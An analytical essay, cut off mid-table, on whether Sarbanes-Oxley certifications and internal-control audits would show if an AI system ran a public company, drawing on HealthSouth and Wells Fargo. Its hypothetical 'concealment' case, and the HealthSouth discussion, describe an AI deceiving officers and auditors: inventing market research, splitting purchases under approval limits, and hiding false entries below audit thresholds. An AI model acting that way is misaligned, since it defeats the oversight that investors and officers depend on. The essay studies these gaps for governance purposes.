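# Sarbanes-Oxley certifications and internal-control audits as tests of whether humans run a public company

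## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, and the question of who decides

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US federal law about the financial reports of public companies, meaning companies that sell shares or bonds to the general public. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. It also requires management to examine the procedures that produce the company's figures, and at many companies an outside auditor must examine them too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, writes the detailed rules and receives the reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created, sets the standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that do them.

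Congress wrote the Act quickly after a run of accounting scandals. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. The Act became law on July 30. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025), a scholar of corporate governance, told a House subcommittee that regulators had spent the 1990s on smaller reforms. The SEC had campaigned against manipulated earnings, and the stock exchanges had begun to require that the board members who deal with the auditor be independent and able to read accounts. Cunningham thinks the Act now costs too much, but he doesn't dispute that the scandals prompted it.

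Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 out of concern that executives were running their companies and lying about the results. It was not addressing the possibility that someone or something other than the executives was running the company. If an AI system came to make a public company's decisions, would the signatures and audits reveal it, or would they show only that humans had signed? Answering that requires knowing exactly what the humans sign.

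### What the two officers sign

Two sections of the Act call for a signed statement, or certification. Section 302 is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and it directs the SEC to require the statement from the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, "or persons performing similar functions", in every annual and quarterly report. The statement has six parts:

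1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits none that it needs in order not to mislead. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it.)
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.
4. The officers are responsible for the internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches the officers from others in the company, have evaluated whether they work, and have reported their conclusions.
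5. The officers have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls.
6. The officers have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The officer certifies accuracy only as far as her knowledge goes. But she also certifies, without that limit, that she has set up a system for keeping herself informed, which makes it somewhat harder for an executive to avoid responsibility by choosing not to know things.

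Section 906, codified in the U.S. Code as *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires a shorter statement, backed by criminal penalties. The two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the securities laws and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The wording doesn't limit the certification to what the officers know, but the penalties apply only to an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short. That officer faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the violation is willful.

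At first, some companies sent the section 906 statement to the SEC as a private letter. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), the release that put section 404 into effect, ended this by requiring companies to attach both certifications to their reports as exhibits, which anyone can look up.

### The yearly report on internal control

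Section 404, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers internal control over financial reporting. Section 404(a) requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate internal control and to give management's assessment of whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to attest to that assessment, following PCAOB standards. In practice, the auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on them. Smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from this auditor attestation.

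The SEC's rules require management to state whether the company's internal controls are effective. It may not say only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest they aren't. Management must keep evidence of how it designed and tested the controls, and asking people whether the controls work is generally not enough. Other staff may run the tests under management's supervision, but management may not hand the assessment over to the auditor.

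Rule 13a-15 defines internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as a process "to provide reasonable assurance regarding the reliability of financial reporting" (eCFR, *Controls and procedures*, as of June 2026). The two principal officers design or supervise the process, and the board, management and other personnel carry it out. It includes procedures for keeping records that accurately reflect the company's transactions; for recording those transactions properly and making sure that money comes in and goes out only as management and directors have authorized; and for preventing, or catching in time, unauthorized uses of the company's assets that are large enough to matter to the accounts. Examples of such controls are a rule that two people must sign every large check and a monthly comparison of the company's cash records with its bank statements.

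The same rule defines disclosure controls, the procedures meant to ensure that whatever the company must report to the SEC, financial or otherwise, is recorded and reported on time, and that it reaches management early enough "to allow timely decisions regarding required disclosure". If a factory loses its operating license, disclosure controls should ensure that the people who write the annual report find out. Disclosure controls and ICFR overlap largely but not completely. For example, the SEC says a company might count the two-signature rule for checks as ICFR but leave it out of its disclosure controls. Management evaluates disclosure controls every quarter and ICFR in full once a year.

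Management cannot call ICFR effective if it has even one material weakness. The SEC defines a material weakness, in wording reproduced by Securities Lawyer 101's *Disclosure controls and procedures*, as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates "a reasonable possibility" that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Because the definition covers what could happen, a company can have completely accurate accounts and a material weakness in the same year.

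The controls must provide "reasonable assurance," a standard deliberately set below certainty. For example, requiring two signatures on a check makes theft harder but won't stop two signatories who steal together.

For a yardstick, most US companies use a framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. COSO is a private body that five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor. It published its first framework in 1992 and the current one, COSO's *Internal Control* (2013), two decades later. The SEC accepts the COSO framework without insisting on it; any framework will do that is free from bias, reasonably complete, relevant, and the product of a public consultation. The 2013 version divides internal control into five components:

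- The control environment is the company's standards of conduct, its lines of authority, the board's oversight and the way it holds people to account.
- Risk assessment is the work of finding out what could go wrong, including fraud.
- Control activities are the checks themselves, such as approvals, reconciliations, and the separation of duties so that no one person can both order a payment and record it.
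- Information and communication covers how the people who operate the controls get the facts they need.
- Monitoring activities test whether all of this still works.

COSO's framework lists seventeen principles under its five components, and several were plainly written with humans in mind. For example, companies should attract "competent individuals" and hold "individuals accountable" for their part in internal control. COSO explains in the framework that its definition means people put internal control into effect through what they do at every level, and that manuals and systems are not enough.

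### Three questions that look like one

Whether a company's accounts are right, who answers if they are wrong, and who made the decisions they record are three separate questions. Signed accounts, tested controls and accountable officers therefore do not establish that the officers run the company.

Most of the requirements above are meant to make accounts accurate, but how well they do so is open to argument. Cunningham points out that a company with poor controls can have correct accounts, and that one with good controls can still have a material error in its accounts. Cunningham also cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, on companies that had to correct such errors. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8 to 26 percent of the internal-control reports that preceded a correction had cited the problem behind it. That is a weak record for an early-warning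 system, though the figures leave out the errors that controls stopped.

The Act is more explicit about who is accountable. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign the certifications, and section 906 exposes them to prison. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, section 304 requires both officers to repay the bonuses they received in the twelve months after the faulty figures came out, along with their profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The text doesn't limit this to misconduct by the officers themselves.

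The Act does not directly test who makes a company's decisions. None of the six parts of the section 302 statement is about who chose to open a factory or buy a rival. COSO deliberately excludes such choices in its full text: "Making strategic decisions impacting the entity's objectives is not part of internal control." It treats having an independent board as part of internal control but excludes many of the board's decisions. In 2003, some commenters asked the SEC for a broader definition that included corporate governance and risk management across the whole business. The SEC declined because it read section 404 as a provision about financial reporting, it had heard many complaints that even the narrow version would be expensive, and auditors had not traditionally tested controls outside that boundary.

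The rules come closest to addressing who decides when the definition of ICFR uses the word "authorizations". Money may leave the company only as management and directors have authorized. On an ordinary reading, managers and directors are humans, so a human has to authorize spending. But a human can authorize a purchase without choosing it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, whose accounting provisions the SEC treated as consistent with its own definition, refers to management's "general or specific authorization". If a board resolves that a piece of software may commit up to $50 million on any one purchase, everything the software buys within that limit has general authorization, even though no human picked any of it.

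COSO insists that effective control requires judgment as well as obedience to procedure, but this is mostly judgment about how many controls to have, where to put them, and whether they still work. A company whose managers had stopped exercising judgment would seem to fail on the control environment, whatever its paperwork looked like. Yet managers could take great care over controls and leave prices and acquisitions to a machine. COSO's demand for judgment matters more where the machine does the accounting, because choosing accounting policies and preparing the figures are squarely within ICFR. The rules also explicitly reserve a few decisions for management, which must conclude whether the controls are effective and decide what the company has to disclose.

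### The example company

The distinction is easier to test on an invented company with revenue of $2 billion a year and a pre-tax profit of $200 million. Its auditor sets materiality, the size of error that would matter to investors, at $10 million, following a common rule of thumb of 5 percent of pre-tax profit. Its publicly held shares are worth $1.5 billion, which is enough to require auditor attestation today but below the $2 billion threshold that the SEC (2026) has proposed. An AI system chooses the company's prices, suppliers, investments and acquisitions. It also drafts the accounting estimates, which are figures that nobody can look up, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid.

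Suppose the AI decides that the company should buy a competitor for $300 million, which is a year and a half's profit and thirty times materiality. If the accountants record the price, assets and debts correctly, the accounts contain no misstatement and the controls over financial reporting have worked, whether the purchase proves brilliant or ruinous. Now suppose the AI estimates that customers will fail to pay $8 million when the evidence supports $20 million. Profit is then overstated by $12 million, which is more than materiality, and if the controls don't catch the error, there may well be a material weakness. The certifications and audits are designed to catch this kind of error, and they would not flag the much larger purchase as long as the books describe it properly.

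The AI could hold this position in three ways, and a test would have to meet different conditions to reveal the AI's role in each.

Under **open delegation**, the board hands the decisions to the AI by resolution and the annual report tells investors so. The test here is whether a certification or an audit step would force the company to restore that paragraph if next year's report left it out. Disclosure controls help only indirectly, because they cover information that the company must disclose, and some other rule has to create that duty. Without such a rule, the test depends on the part of the section 302 statement about misleading omissions. A report that praised the management team's eye for acquisitions without mentioning the AI might violate it, but one that said nothing on the subject would be much harder to fault. A test would also have to check the paragraph against practice, since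 a company can overstate what its AI does as easily as it can understate it.

Under **nominal approval**, the AI proposes and humans approve whatever it proposes. A purchasing manager who approves 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, for example, has an average of 72 seconds for each. The log records that an authorized person approved each purchase before the money went out, so a tester who checks only for approvals will find every one. To detect nominal approval, a test must distinguish approvals that involved a decision from those that didn't. It would have to examine whether the manager has any source of information besides the AI, whether she can explain what she approved, and what happens when she refuses. Her refusal rate alone is weak evidence, because an attentive manager with an excellent adviser would also rarely refuse. A better check might be to slip a few deliberately bad proposals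 into the queue and see whether she stops them.

**Concealment** occurs when the AI deceives the officers and the auditor. It might invent the market research behind an acquisition, or split a large purchase into pieces that each fall below the limit for human approval. The officers believe they run the company, so their certifications are sincere and may be true so far as they rest on the officers' knowledge. Other parts of the Act also fit this case badly. The duty to report fraud to the auditor covers fraud that involves management or employees, and an AI system is neither in the ordinary sense. Section 303 forbids misleading an auditor, but in the U.S. Code the ban applies to officers, directors and persons acting under their direction.

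To reveal concealment, a test would need evidence that the AI could not have written or altered, such as a confirmation the auditor gets directly from a bank. It would also have to trace the deception to the AI, because an auditor who finds a false invoice may well suspect a dishonest employee instead. But if the AI steered the officers with invented market research and recorded every resulting transaction accurately, there would be no misstatement for an auditor to find.

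## HealthSouth: what an officer's signature certifies

HealthSouth, a chain of surgery and rehabilitation centers based in Birmingham, Alabama, was the first real test of the certification requirement. Its executives entered the first guilty pleas under the Act's new provisions, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *HealthSouth Executives Implicated in Government Probe* (2003). Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive tried for false certification. He argued that he hadn't known the accounts were false, and the jury acquitted him. That defense mattered so much because of how the certificate is worded.

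### The section 302 certificate

SEC Rule 13a-14 requires a separate certificate from each of the two officers, and the SEC has fixed the wording. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) prints it with an instruction to give it "exactly as set forth", so an officer can't add a sentence about the software she relied on. She also can't have someone else sign for her. A power of attorney is enough for some other filings, but eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the text of the parallel Rule 15d-14, doesn't allow it for the certificate. An AI system couldn't sign either, since the form opens with "I" and the name of "the certifying individual".

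In the first paragraph of the certificate, the officer states that she has reviewed the report, but the certificate doesn't define "reviewed." FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies preparing their certifications, takes it to mean that she has read and understood the entire filing and could explain why she believes each statement in it. This is cautious professional advice that goes somewhat beyond the certificate's text.

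The certificate's second paragraph covers untrue statements and misleading omissions, and the third covers the fair presentation of the company's finances. Both begin "Based on my knowledge". The SEC introduced the certificate in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), where it explained that this phrase wasn't meant to change officers' existing duties.

The SEC reads the third paragraph broadly. Accounts can follow every accounting rule and still fail it, because a fair presentation includes choosing suitable accounting policies and adding whatever else investors need for an accurate picture. The paragraph also covers management's discussion and analysis, the narrative part of the report where a company explains its results. If the example company's AI chose a permitted accounting method that happened to make the year's profit look better, the officer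 would be certifying that choice as well as the arithmetic.

The fourth paragraph concerns controls, and here the SEC's form is looser than the statute. Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) has the officers say that they "have designed" the internal controls. The form also lets them say that they had the controls designed "under our supervision". This is realistic, since chief executives don't draw up reconciliation procedures, but the phrase doesn't require the designer to be human. An AI could design the example company's controls, and the statement would be true as long as the officers really supervised it.

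The same paragraph contains the only clause that might reveal an AI's role. The officers certify that the report discloses any change during the latest quarter that has materially affected ICFR, or is reasonably likely to. If the example company moved its bad-debt estimates from a team of credit analysts to the AI in the third quarter, the officers would probably have to disclose the change in that quarter's report. They wouldn't have to repeat the disclosure in later quarters. The clause also wouldn't apply if they gave the AI control of prices or acquisitions, because those choices lie outside ICFR.

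In the fifth and last paragraph, the officers certify that they have reported fraud and every significant deficiency and material weakness in ICFR to the auditor and the audit committee. The certificate does not identify who made the company's business decisions.

The SEC's 2002 release does not require officers to certify Form 8-K, on which companies announce important events between their regular reports. The example company would announce its $300 million acquisition, the AI's largest decision, on that form, so investors would first learn of it from a document that no officer had certified. The company's disclosure controls would still have to cover the form.

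### What the criminal penalties require

Under Section 906, an officer can go to prison for a false certification. Both tiers of penalties in the U.S. Code (2022) apply only if she knows the report does not meet the section's requirements, and the higher tier also requires that she certify it "willfully".

The drafting is odd because it's hard to picture someone signing a report she knows to be false without doing so willfully. In other criminal cases, courts often take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, the lower tier would cover an officer who knew the report was wrong but didn't realize that signing it was a crime. An officer who is only careless, even extremely so, commits neither offense.

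### How HealthSouth inflated its earnings

HealthSouth went public in 1986. In March 2003 the SEC sued the company and Scrushy, alleging in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Further investigation raised the total to $2.7 billion over seven years, beginning in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth in Settlement With SEC*.

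The SEC alleged that the fraud began soon after the company went public, when Scrushy instructed senior officers to inflate earnings to match Wall Street analysts' expectations. Deseret News' *HealthSouth faces fraud charges* reports that, according to the complaint, senior accountants held what they called "family meetings" to make up the difference when the real results fell short. One of their methods was to alter the account for contractual adjustments, the gap between a clinic's list prices and what insurers actually pay. Because that figure is an estimate, a false entry left little paper trail.

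The SEC pointed out in *HealthSouth Corporation and Richard M. Scrushy* (2003) that each false dollar of earnings also needed a false dollar of assets. The accountants put many of these into property and equipment, spread across many facilities. They knew that the auditor, Ernst & Young, examined additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain size, so they kept their entries below it. A former bookkeeper put the threshold at $5,000. Falsifying $1.4 billion in entries smaller than that would take more than 280,000 of them. This would take a team of accountants years, but an AI agent with access to the ledger could do it in an afternoon and vary the amounts and descriptions as it went.

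American Medical News (2005) reported that by June 2005 at least 18 former executives had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the accounts. They included all five former chief financial officers: Aaron Beam, Michael Martin, William Owens, Weston Smith and Malcolm McVay. Smith and Owens admitted to false certification.

Smith's conduct is the best evidence in the case that certification can affect what an officer does. He testified that he balked at signing the report for the second quarter of 2002, the first the Act covered, and that Scrushy persuaded him to sign. The following March he went to prosecutors and exposed the fraud, which had survived about sixteen years of audits. He did so within eight months of a law that made the finance chief sign personally and face prison for a false certification. The SEC was already looking into Scrushy's share sales, so the certificate wasn't the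 only pressure, but it does seem to have frightened Smith, who knew about the fraud.

### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Scrushy was chief executive under the new law only briefly. According to the SEC, he stepped down on August 27, 2002, four weeks after the Act became law, and returned to the post on January 6, 2003. The deadline for the second-quarter report fell within those four weeks.

The government charged him with much more than signing a false certification. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CEO Accused of Huge Fraud* reported an 85-count indictment accusing him of inflating earnings and giving subordinates financial inducements not to confess. Prosecutors also tried to seize almost $279 million of his assets. The SEC's *Kenneth K. Livesay, Angela C. Ayers, Kay Morgan, Cathy C. Edwards* alleged that since 1991 he had sold shares for more than $170 million while knowing the company's real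 results, which, if true, gave him an obvious motive.

Several of the finance chiefs testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud, and the jury heard conversations that Owens had secretly recorded for the FBI. The defense answered that the finance chiefs had run the fraud themselves, had hidden it from him, and were now blaming him to shorten their sentences. Scrushy didn't testify, but before the trial he had told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he signed based on what his staff gave him. The jurors had gone almost two weeks without a verdict when Accounting Today's *HealthSouth to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC* appeared. On June 28, 2005, they acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

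Jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so Scrushy's acquittal doesn't show that he knew nothing. He fared worse in civil cases, which require less proof. The SEC's suit ended with an $81 million settlement and a bar on running public companies. NYU Law's *Richard M. Scrushy* dates the settlement to April 2007. In 2009 an Alabama judge, ruling in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf, found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion.

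Prosecutors failed to convict the chief executive even with testimony from five finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty and a set of secret recordings. If an AI had kept HealthSouth's books, there might have been no conspirators to testify about what he knew. But the AI system might have kept a full log of his questions and its answers, which would be harder to discredit than a witness who hopes for a lighter sentence, though much would depend on who controlled the log.

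### Choosing not to know

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it, so an officer can't escape a charge of knowing misconduct that way. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The test requires more than recklessness or negligence. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

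Under this test, the better the AI's record, the harder it is to convict an officer who relies on it without checking. Suppose the example company's chief financial officer suspects that the AI's $8 million estimate of unpaid bills is far too low, and cancels a review to avoid learning the answer. That is willful blindness. If instead she has never checked any of the AI's estimates because all of them have turned out well, she has done no more checking, but she isn't willfully blind because she doesn't believe that this one is probably wrong.

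### Liability with less proof of knowledge

The SEC can bring civil cases in which it has to prove less than section 906 requires. The leading case is *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Peter Jensen founded Basin Water, which made water-treatment units, and Thomas Tekulve was its chief financial officer. The SEC accused them of reporting revenue from sales that were conditional or unfinished, and from sales to entities that bought the units with money Basin had lent them. Basin restated its accounts for 2006 and 2007 after both men had left.

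The appeals court held that officers break Rule 13a-14 if they sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". It looked up "certify" in a dictionary and concluded that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". The trial judge had held that the rule punished officers only for failing to certify. On that view, an officer who signed a false certificate had complied with the rule, and the SEC would have had to sue under the general fraud provisions.

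That standard could matter a lot for an officer who signs whatever an AI drafts, because it shifts the focus from what she knew to why she believed it. Its reach is unclear. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement*, a law firm's note on the case, notes that the majority declined to decide what mental state the SEC must prove. Judge Bea, writing separately, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. The majority did cite another appeals court's decision that rules of this kind require no proof of intent to deceive, according to the JD Supra commentary. The decision in this case also didn't settle whether Jensen and Tekulve had done anything wrong. The trial judge had cleared them without a jury, and the appeals court sent the case back because the SEC was entitled to one.

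The court's other holding concerned section 304, which requires the two officers to repay bonuses and profits from selling company stock after a restatement that results from misconduct. The Ninth Circuit held that misconduct by anyone at the company can trigger repayment, because the phrase "as a result of misconduct" describes the company's failure to comply. The trial judge had thought it meant the officers' own misconduct. The bill's history supported the Ninth Circuit's reading, since one House version would have limited repayment to officers and directors who had themselves misbehaved, and Congress did not adopt that wording. An innocent chief executive may therefore have to repay a year's bonus because of her subordinates' misconduct.

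Section 304 still requires misconduct by someone. If the example company's AI makes an honest error in its bad-debt estimate and the company must restate its accounts, there may be no misconduct. If the AI deliberately falsifies the estimate, a court would have to decide whether software can commit misconduct on a company's behalf, and no court seems to have done so. The question has mattered less since 2022, when the SEC adopted a separate rule under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requiring listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from their executives after a restatement, whether or not there was misconduct.

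These civil routes make careless signing riskier for an officer, which gives her a reason to check what the AI produces. But they apply only when there is a false report or a restatement, so an AI that ran the example company and kept accurate books would never trigger them.

### Whether the first certificates told investors anything

If officers' signatures give investors new information, share prices should respond to them. In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the top two officers of nearly a thousand of the largest US companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. For most of the companies, the deadline was August 14. In a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Empirical Finance*, the economists Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem compared companies whose officers certified with companies whose officers didn't. If the certifications were informative,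 share prices should have risen relative to the market in the first group and fallen in the second.

They found no significant reaction in either group, and suggested that investors had already worked out which companies had doubtful accounts and priced in the news. But few companies failed to certify, so a modest effect in that group would be hard to detect. They also measured only what investors learned, and certifying might still make officers more careful. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did find that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their officers certified.

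HealthSouth was among the companies under the order, and Scrushy swore to the accuracy of its accounts that August. An investor who bought shares because of his oath would have lost heavily.

### The signatures underneath

The chief executive of a large company can't check its figures personally, so most companies have lower-level managers sign sub-certifications, which state that the information from their parts of the business is accurate and complete. The chief executive and chief financial officer rely on these statements when they sign their own certifications. The Act doesn't require sub-certifications. Companies adopted them to give the two officers a basis for signing, and an officer can also cite them if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

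EY, which audited HealthSouth, worked with the Society for Corporate Governance to survey 102 companies in November and December 2025. EY's report, *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), found that 92 percent of them use sub-certifications every quarter. Half collect them from 11 to 30 people, and a quarter from more than 50.

The survey also shows which managers sign:

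| Department | Companies whose sub-certifiers include it |
|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 96% |
| Legal | 83% |
| Heads of business units | 81% |
| Information technology | 71% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 27% |
| Supply chain | 22% |
| Sales | 18% |
| Strategic planning | 17% |

The example company's AI chooses prices, suppliers, investments and acquisitions. Those choices belong mostly to the departments at the bottom of the table, whose managers seldom sign certifications. That makes sense for a process meant to support financial statements, but it usually leaves out the people best placed to report that an AI has taken over their work.

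In a survey from late 2025, some 85 percent of companies had managers confirm that they complied with internal controls. Only 3 percent, or about three companies, asked whether an AI system contributed to the disclosure or to the information the manager supplied, though more may ask by now. Adding that question would take almost no effort, and EY recommends that companies extend their questionnaires to cover new technologies.

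It is unclear whether managers answer thoughtfully. About two-thirds of companies send everyone the same questionnaire, only 3 percent require regular training, and many reported that the process had seldom or never turned up a concern. That could mean that little was wrong, or that managers answer without much thought. Roughly a third of companies have no formal process for investigating concerns.

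HealthSouth shows a deeper weakness in sub-certification. The people who would have signed there were the ones falsifying the accounts, and their signatures would have strengthened Scrushy's claim that his staff had deceived him. A sub-certification is useful when the signer knows the figures independently and has something to lose by signing falsely. If thirty managers at the example company copy the AI's figures into their forms and confirm them, the chief executive has thirty signatures that all rely on the AI.

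### Whether opaque decisions weaken the certificate

In a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Alex Li argues that an AI agent in the reporting process may break three assumptions behind sections 302 and 404: that humans design, operate and monitor the controls; that a company can identify who operates each one; and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence afterwards. Li's central claim is that a chief executive's certification of "reasonable assurance" may weaken when important figures depend on decision logic that nobody can inspect, or that gives different answers on different runs.

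Sampath (2026), a practitioner, makes a similar argument in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*. An officer's confidence, Sampath writes, used to depend on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment, whereas nobody can question a language model under oath. Sampath describes a client whose software automatically approved payments that met certain thresholds. Every payment passed, but the data behind them was wrong, so the client overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. This example counts against Li's emphasis on opacity, because the threshold rules were transparent and the trouble was that nobody had checked the data.

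One could reply that officers have always relied on work they didn't do. The certificate's wording allows for this, since it refers to controls that others design and information that others pass upward. Human judgment is also opaque. A credit manager who sets aside $20 million for unpaid bills may cite the economy and thirty years of experience, but the chief executive can't reconstruct why he chose $20 million rather than $17 million. She trusts him because his past estimates have been about right.

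She can check an AI in the same way. Within a year or so the example company will know how much its customers failed to pay, and after several years she can compare the AI's estimates with what happened. A good record over many estimates is, in the ordinary sense, a sufficient basis for believing the next one, even if nobody understands how the AI produced it. To that extent the reply succeeds, and Li's claim is too broad.

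Checking past estimates against results works less well for estimates that come up once. After buying its competitor for $300 million, the example company must judge each year whether the business is still worth what it paid. There is no series of past answers to check, and the true value may not be known for a decade. With a human expert, the officer would ask about the assumptions and perhaps hire a second expert. An AI's opacity weakens the certificate in this case. The officer can question the AI too, but its explanation may not describe how it reached the figure. A second opinion also helps less if it comes from the same model or one trained on much the same data.

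The securities rules already address reliance on outsiders in one kind of certificate. The officer who certifies the annual report on asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from a pool of loans, often depends on other companies to collect the payments. Her certificate includes a sentence naming the unaffiliated parties whose information she has reasonably relied on. The ordinary certificate has no such sentence, and an officer may not add one. If the SEC wanted investors to know when an officer had relied on an AI, it could adapt its existing wording.

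The courts have not yet given guidance. In *Sarbanes Oxley and the AI governance gap*, written for the insurance broker WTW, Orr (2026) suggests that AI may change what counts as a reasonable basis for certifying controls. As of March 2026, Orr knew of no securities suit over AI in financial reporting. WTW sells insurance against such suits, so it has some financial interest in companies expecting them.

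### Signing for the example company

Under open delegation, the officers can sign truthfully, because the board has given the decisions to the AI, the company has disclosed this to investors in its report, and nothing in the certificate conflicts with it. However, the rule requires a signature from the principal executive officer or a person "performing similar functions". If the AI performs all of those functions, no human fits the description, yet the company must still file a certificate with a human name on it. Presumably it would keep someone with the title of chief executive to sign, and readers could not tell from the certificate that she did little else.

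Under concealment, the officers also sign sincerely. Section 906 doesn't reach them because they don't know that anything is wrong, which is what Scrushy claimed about himself. The SEC might argue under *Jensen* that they lacked a sufficient basis for signing, but only after the accounts had proved false. The certificate also loses the effect it had on Weston Smith, who knew about the fraud and had to choose between signing and confessing, with his own freedom at stake. No finance chief faces that choice if an AI falsifies the accounts by itself.

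Nominal approval is the hardest case to judge, and whether the officer can sign truthfully depends on what she approves without thinking. If she accepts the $300 million acquisition because the AI proposed it, she can still sign every paragraph truthfully, provided that the report describes the purchase correctly and doesn't credit her with the idea. She may have done her job badly, but the certification doesn't include a statement about how well she did it.

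Suppose instead that she accepts the $8 million bad-debt estimate in the same way, and that the company's list of controls includes her review of it. That control then doesn't operate, and she leaves it out when she certifies that she has evaluated the controls and told the auditor about their serious weaknesses. Scrushy could say that his staff had hidden the false entries from him, but she knows that she didn't read the estimate. If the gap is serious enough to count as a significant deficiency, she has knowingly signed a false certificate.

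Proving it would be difficult. The company's records would show that she opened the estimate and approved it, just as they would if she had spent the morning on it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as an approval four seconds after the file arrived, an email admitting that she never reads such estimates, or a plainly absurd figure that she let through.

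## Wells Fargo: what an audit of internal control examines

The Act's auditor attestation requirement has an outside auditor examine the controls behind executives' certifications. Wells Fargo's auditor concluded every year that the bank's internal control over financial reporting was effective, while sales staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had an incentive plan that gave employees credit for selling more products, and thousands of them cheated to get it. In September 2016 the bank settled with several authorities, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which fined it $100 million. The next month four members of the U.S. Senate (2016), including Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, wrote to KPMG, the bank's auditor. They cited more than a million unauthorized deposit accounts and over 560,000 credit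 card applications, and noted that the bank had dismissed 5,300 employees over five years. They asked whether KPMG had known, and whether it still stood by the clean opinions it had given for 2011 to 2015. KPMG first said it was "confident in our work", as CNN (2016) reported. A month later, in its full answer, it said it had known of the misconduct and still stood by the opinions.

### From the accounts down to the controls

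The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists on the date of management's assessment, which is the last day of the financial year. The auditor does this work alongside the audit of the accounts and uses the same materiality for both, so at the example company it looks for gaps that could let through an error of about $10 million.

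The auditor starts with the financial statements, asks where a large error could arise, and works down to individual controls. A problem that doesn't relate to a figure or a note in the accounts may never come up, however serious it is for customers.

Next the auditor looks at controls that cover the whole company. In evaluating the control environment, it must assess whether management's style of running the business supports reliable reporting, whether top management has integrity, and whether the board or its audit committee understands and oversees the reporting. It must also evaluate how the company closes its books at the end of the year, when accountants choose policies and post the last adjustments. This includes assessing how much of the process runs on information technology and "who participates from management". That is about as close as the standard comes to testing whether humans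 are in charge, and it covers only the preparation of the accounts.

The auditor then identifies the accounts and notes that could contain a material error and, for each one, the claims that could be false, which auditors call assertions. If the example company reports that customers owe it $250 million, it is asserting that the debts exist, that the list of them is complete, that the company has the right to collect them, that they are worth the stated amount, and that the accounts describe them properly. The auditor asks how each assertion could be false. For unpaid bills, the valuation is most likely to be wrong, because some customers won't pay. None of these assertions concerns whether selling to those customers was sensible or whether a person decided to do it.

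Auditors usually look for places where errors could enter by performing walkthroughs, in which they follow one transaction from its origin, through the company's documents and software, to its place in the accounts. At each important step they question the staff about what the procedures require of them. They are also supposed to ask about the other kinds of transactions that pass through the same process. The PCAOB doesn't require walkthroughs, but it says they are frequently the most effective way to understand how transactions start, who authorizes them, and where a misstatement could occur.

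The auditor then tests the controls that matter for each risk and may ignore duplicates. It first evaluates each control's design, meaning whether the control would work if people with enough authority and competence carried it out as written. It then evaluates the control's operation by checking whether it runs that way in practice and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

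Some tests of a control give the auditor stronger evidence than others. For example, a clerk might compare the company's cash records with its bank statements each month. Asking the clerk about the comparison is the weakest test and is never enough by itself. Watching the clerk do it is better, reading the completed comparison is better still, and redoing the comparison is best. The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls.

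The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than controls that depend on a person, as long as the company properly restricts who can use and change its software. If a fully automated control hasn't changed since the last test, the auditor may rely on the old result. Relying on an old result makes sense for a program that multiplies hours by wage rates, but much less for an AI model that its supplier updates every few months, a problem COSO took up in its 2026 guidance.

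Finally, the auditor grades the deficiencies it has found. The grade determines who hears about them.

| Grade | What it means | Whom the auditor tells |
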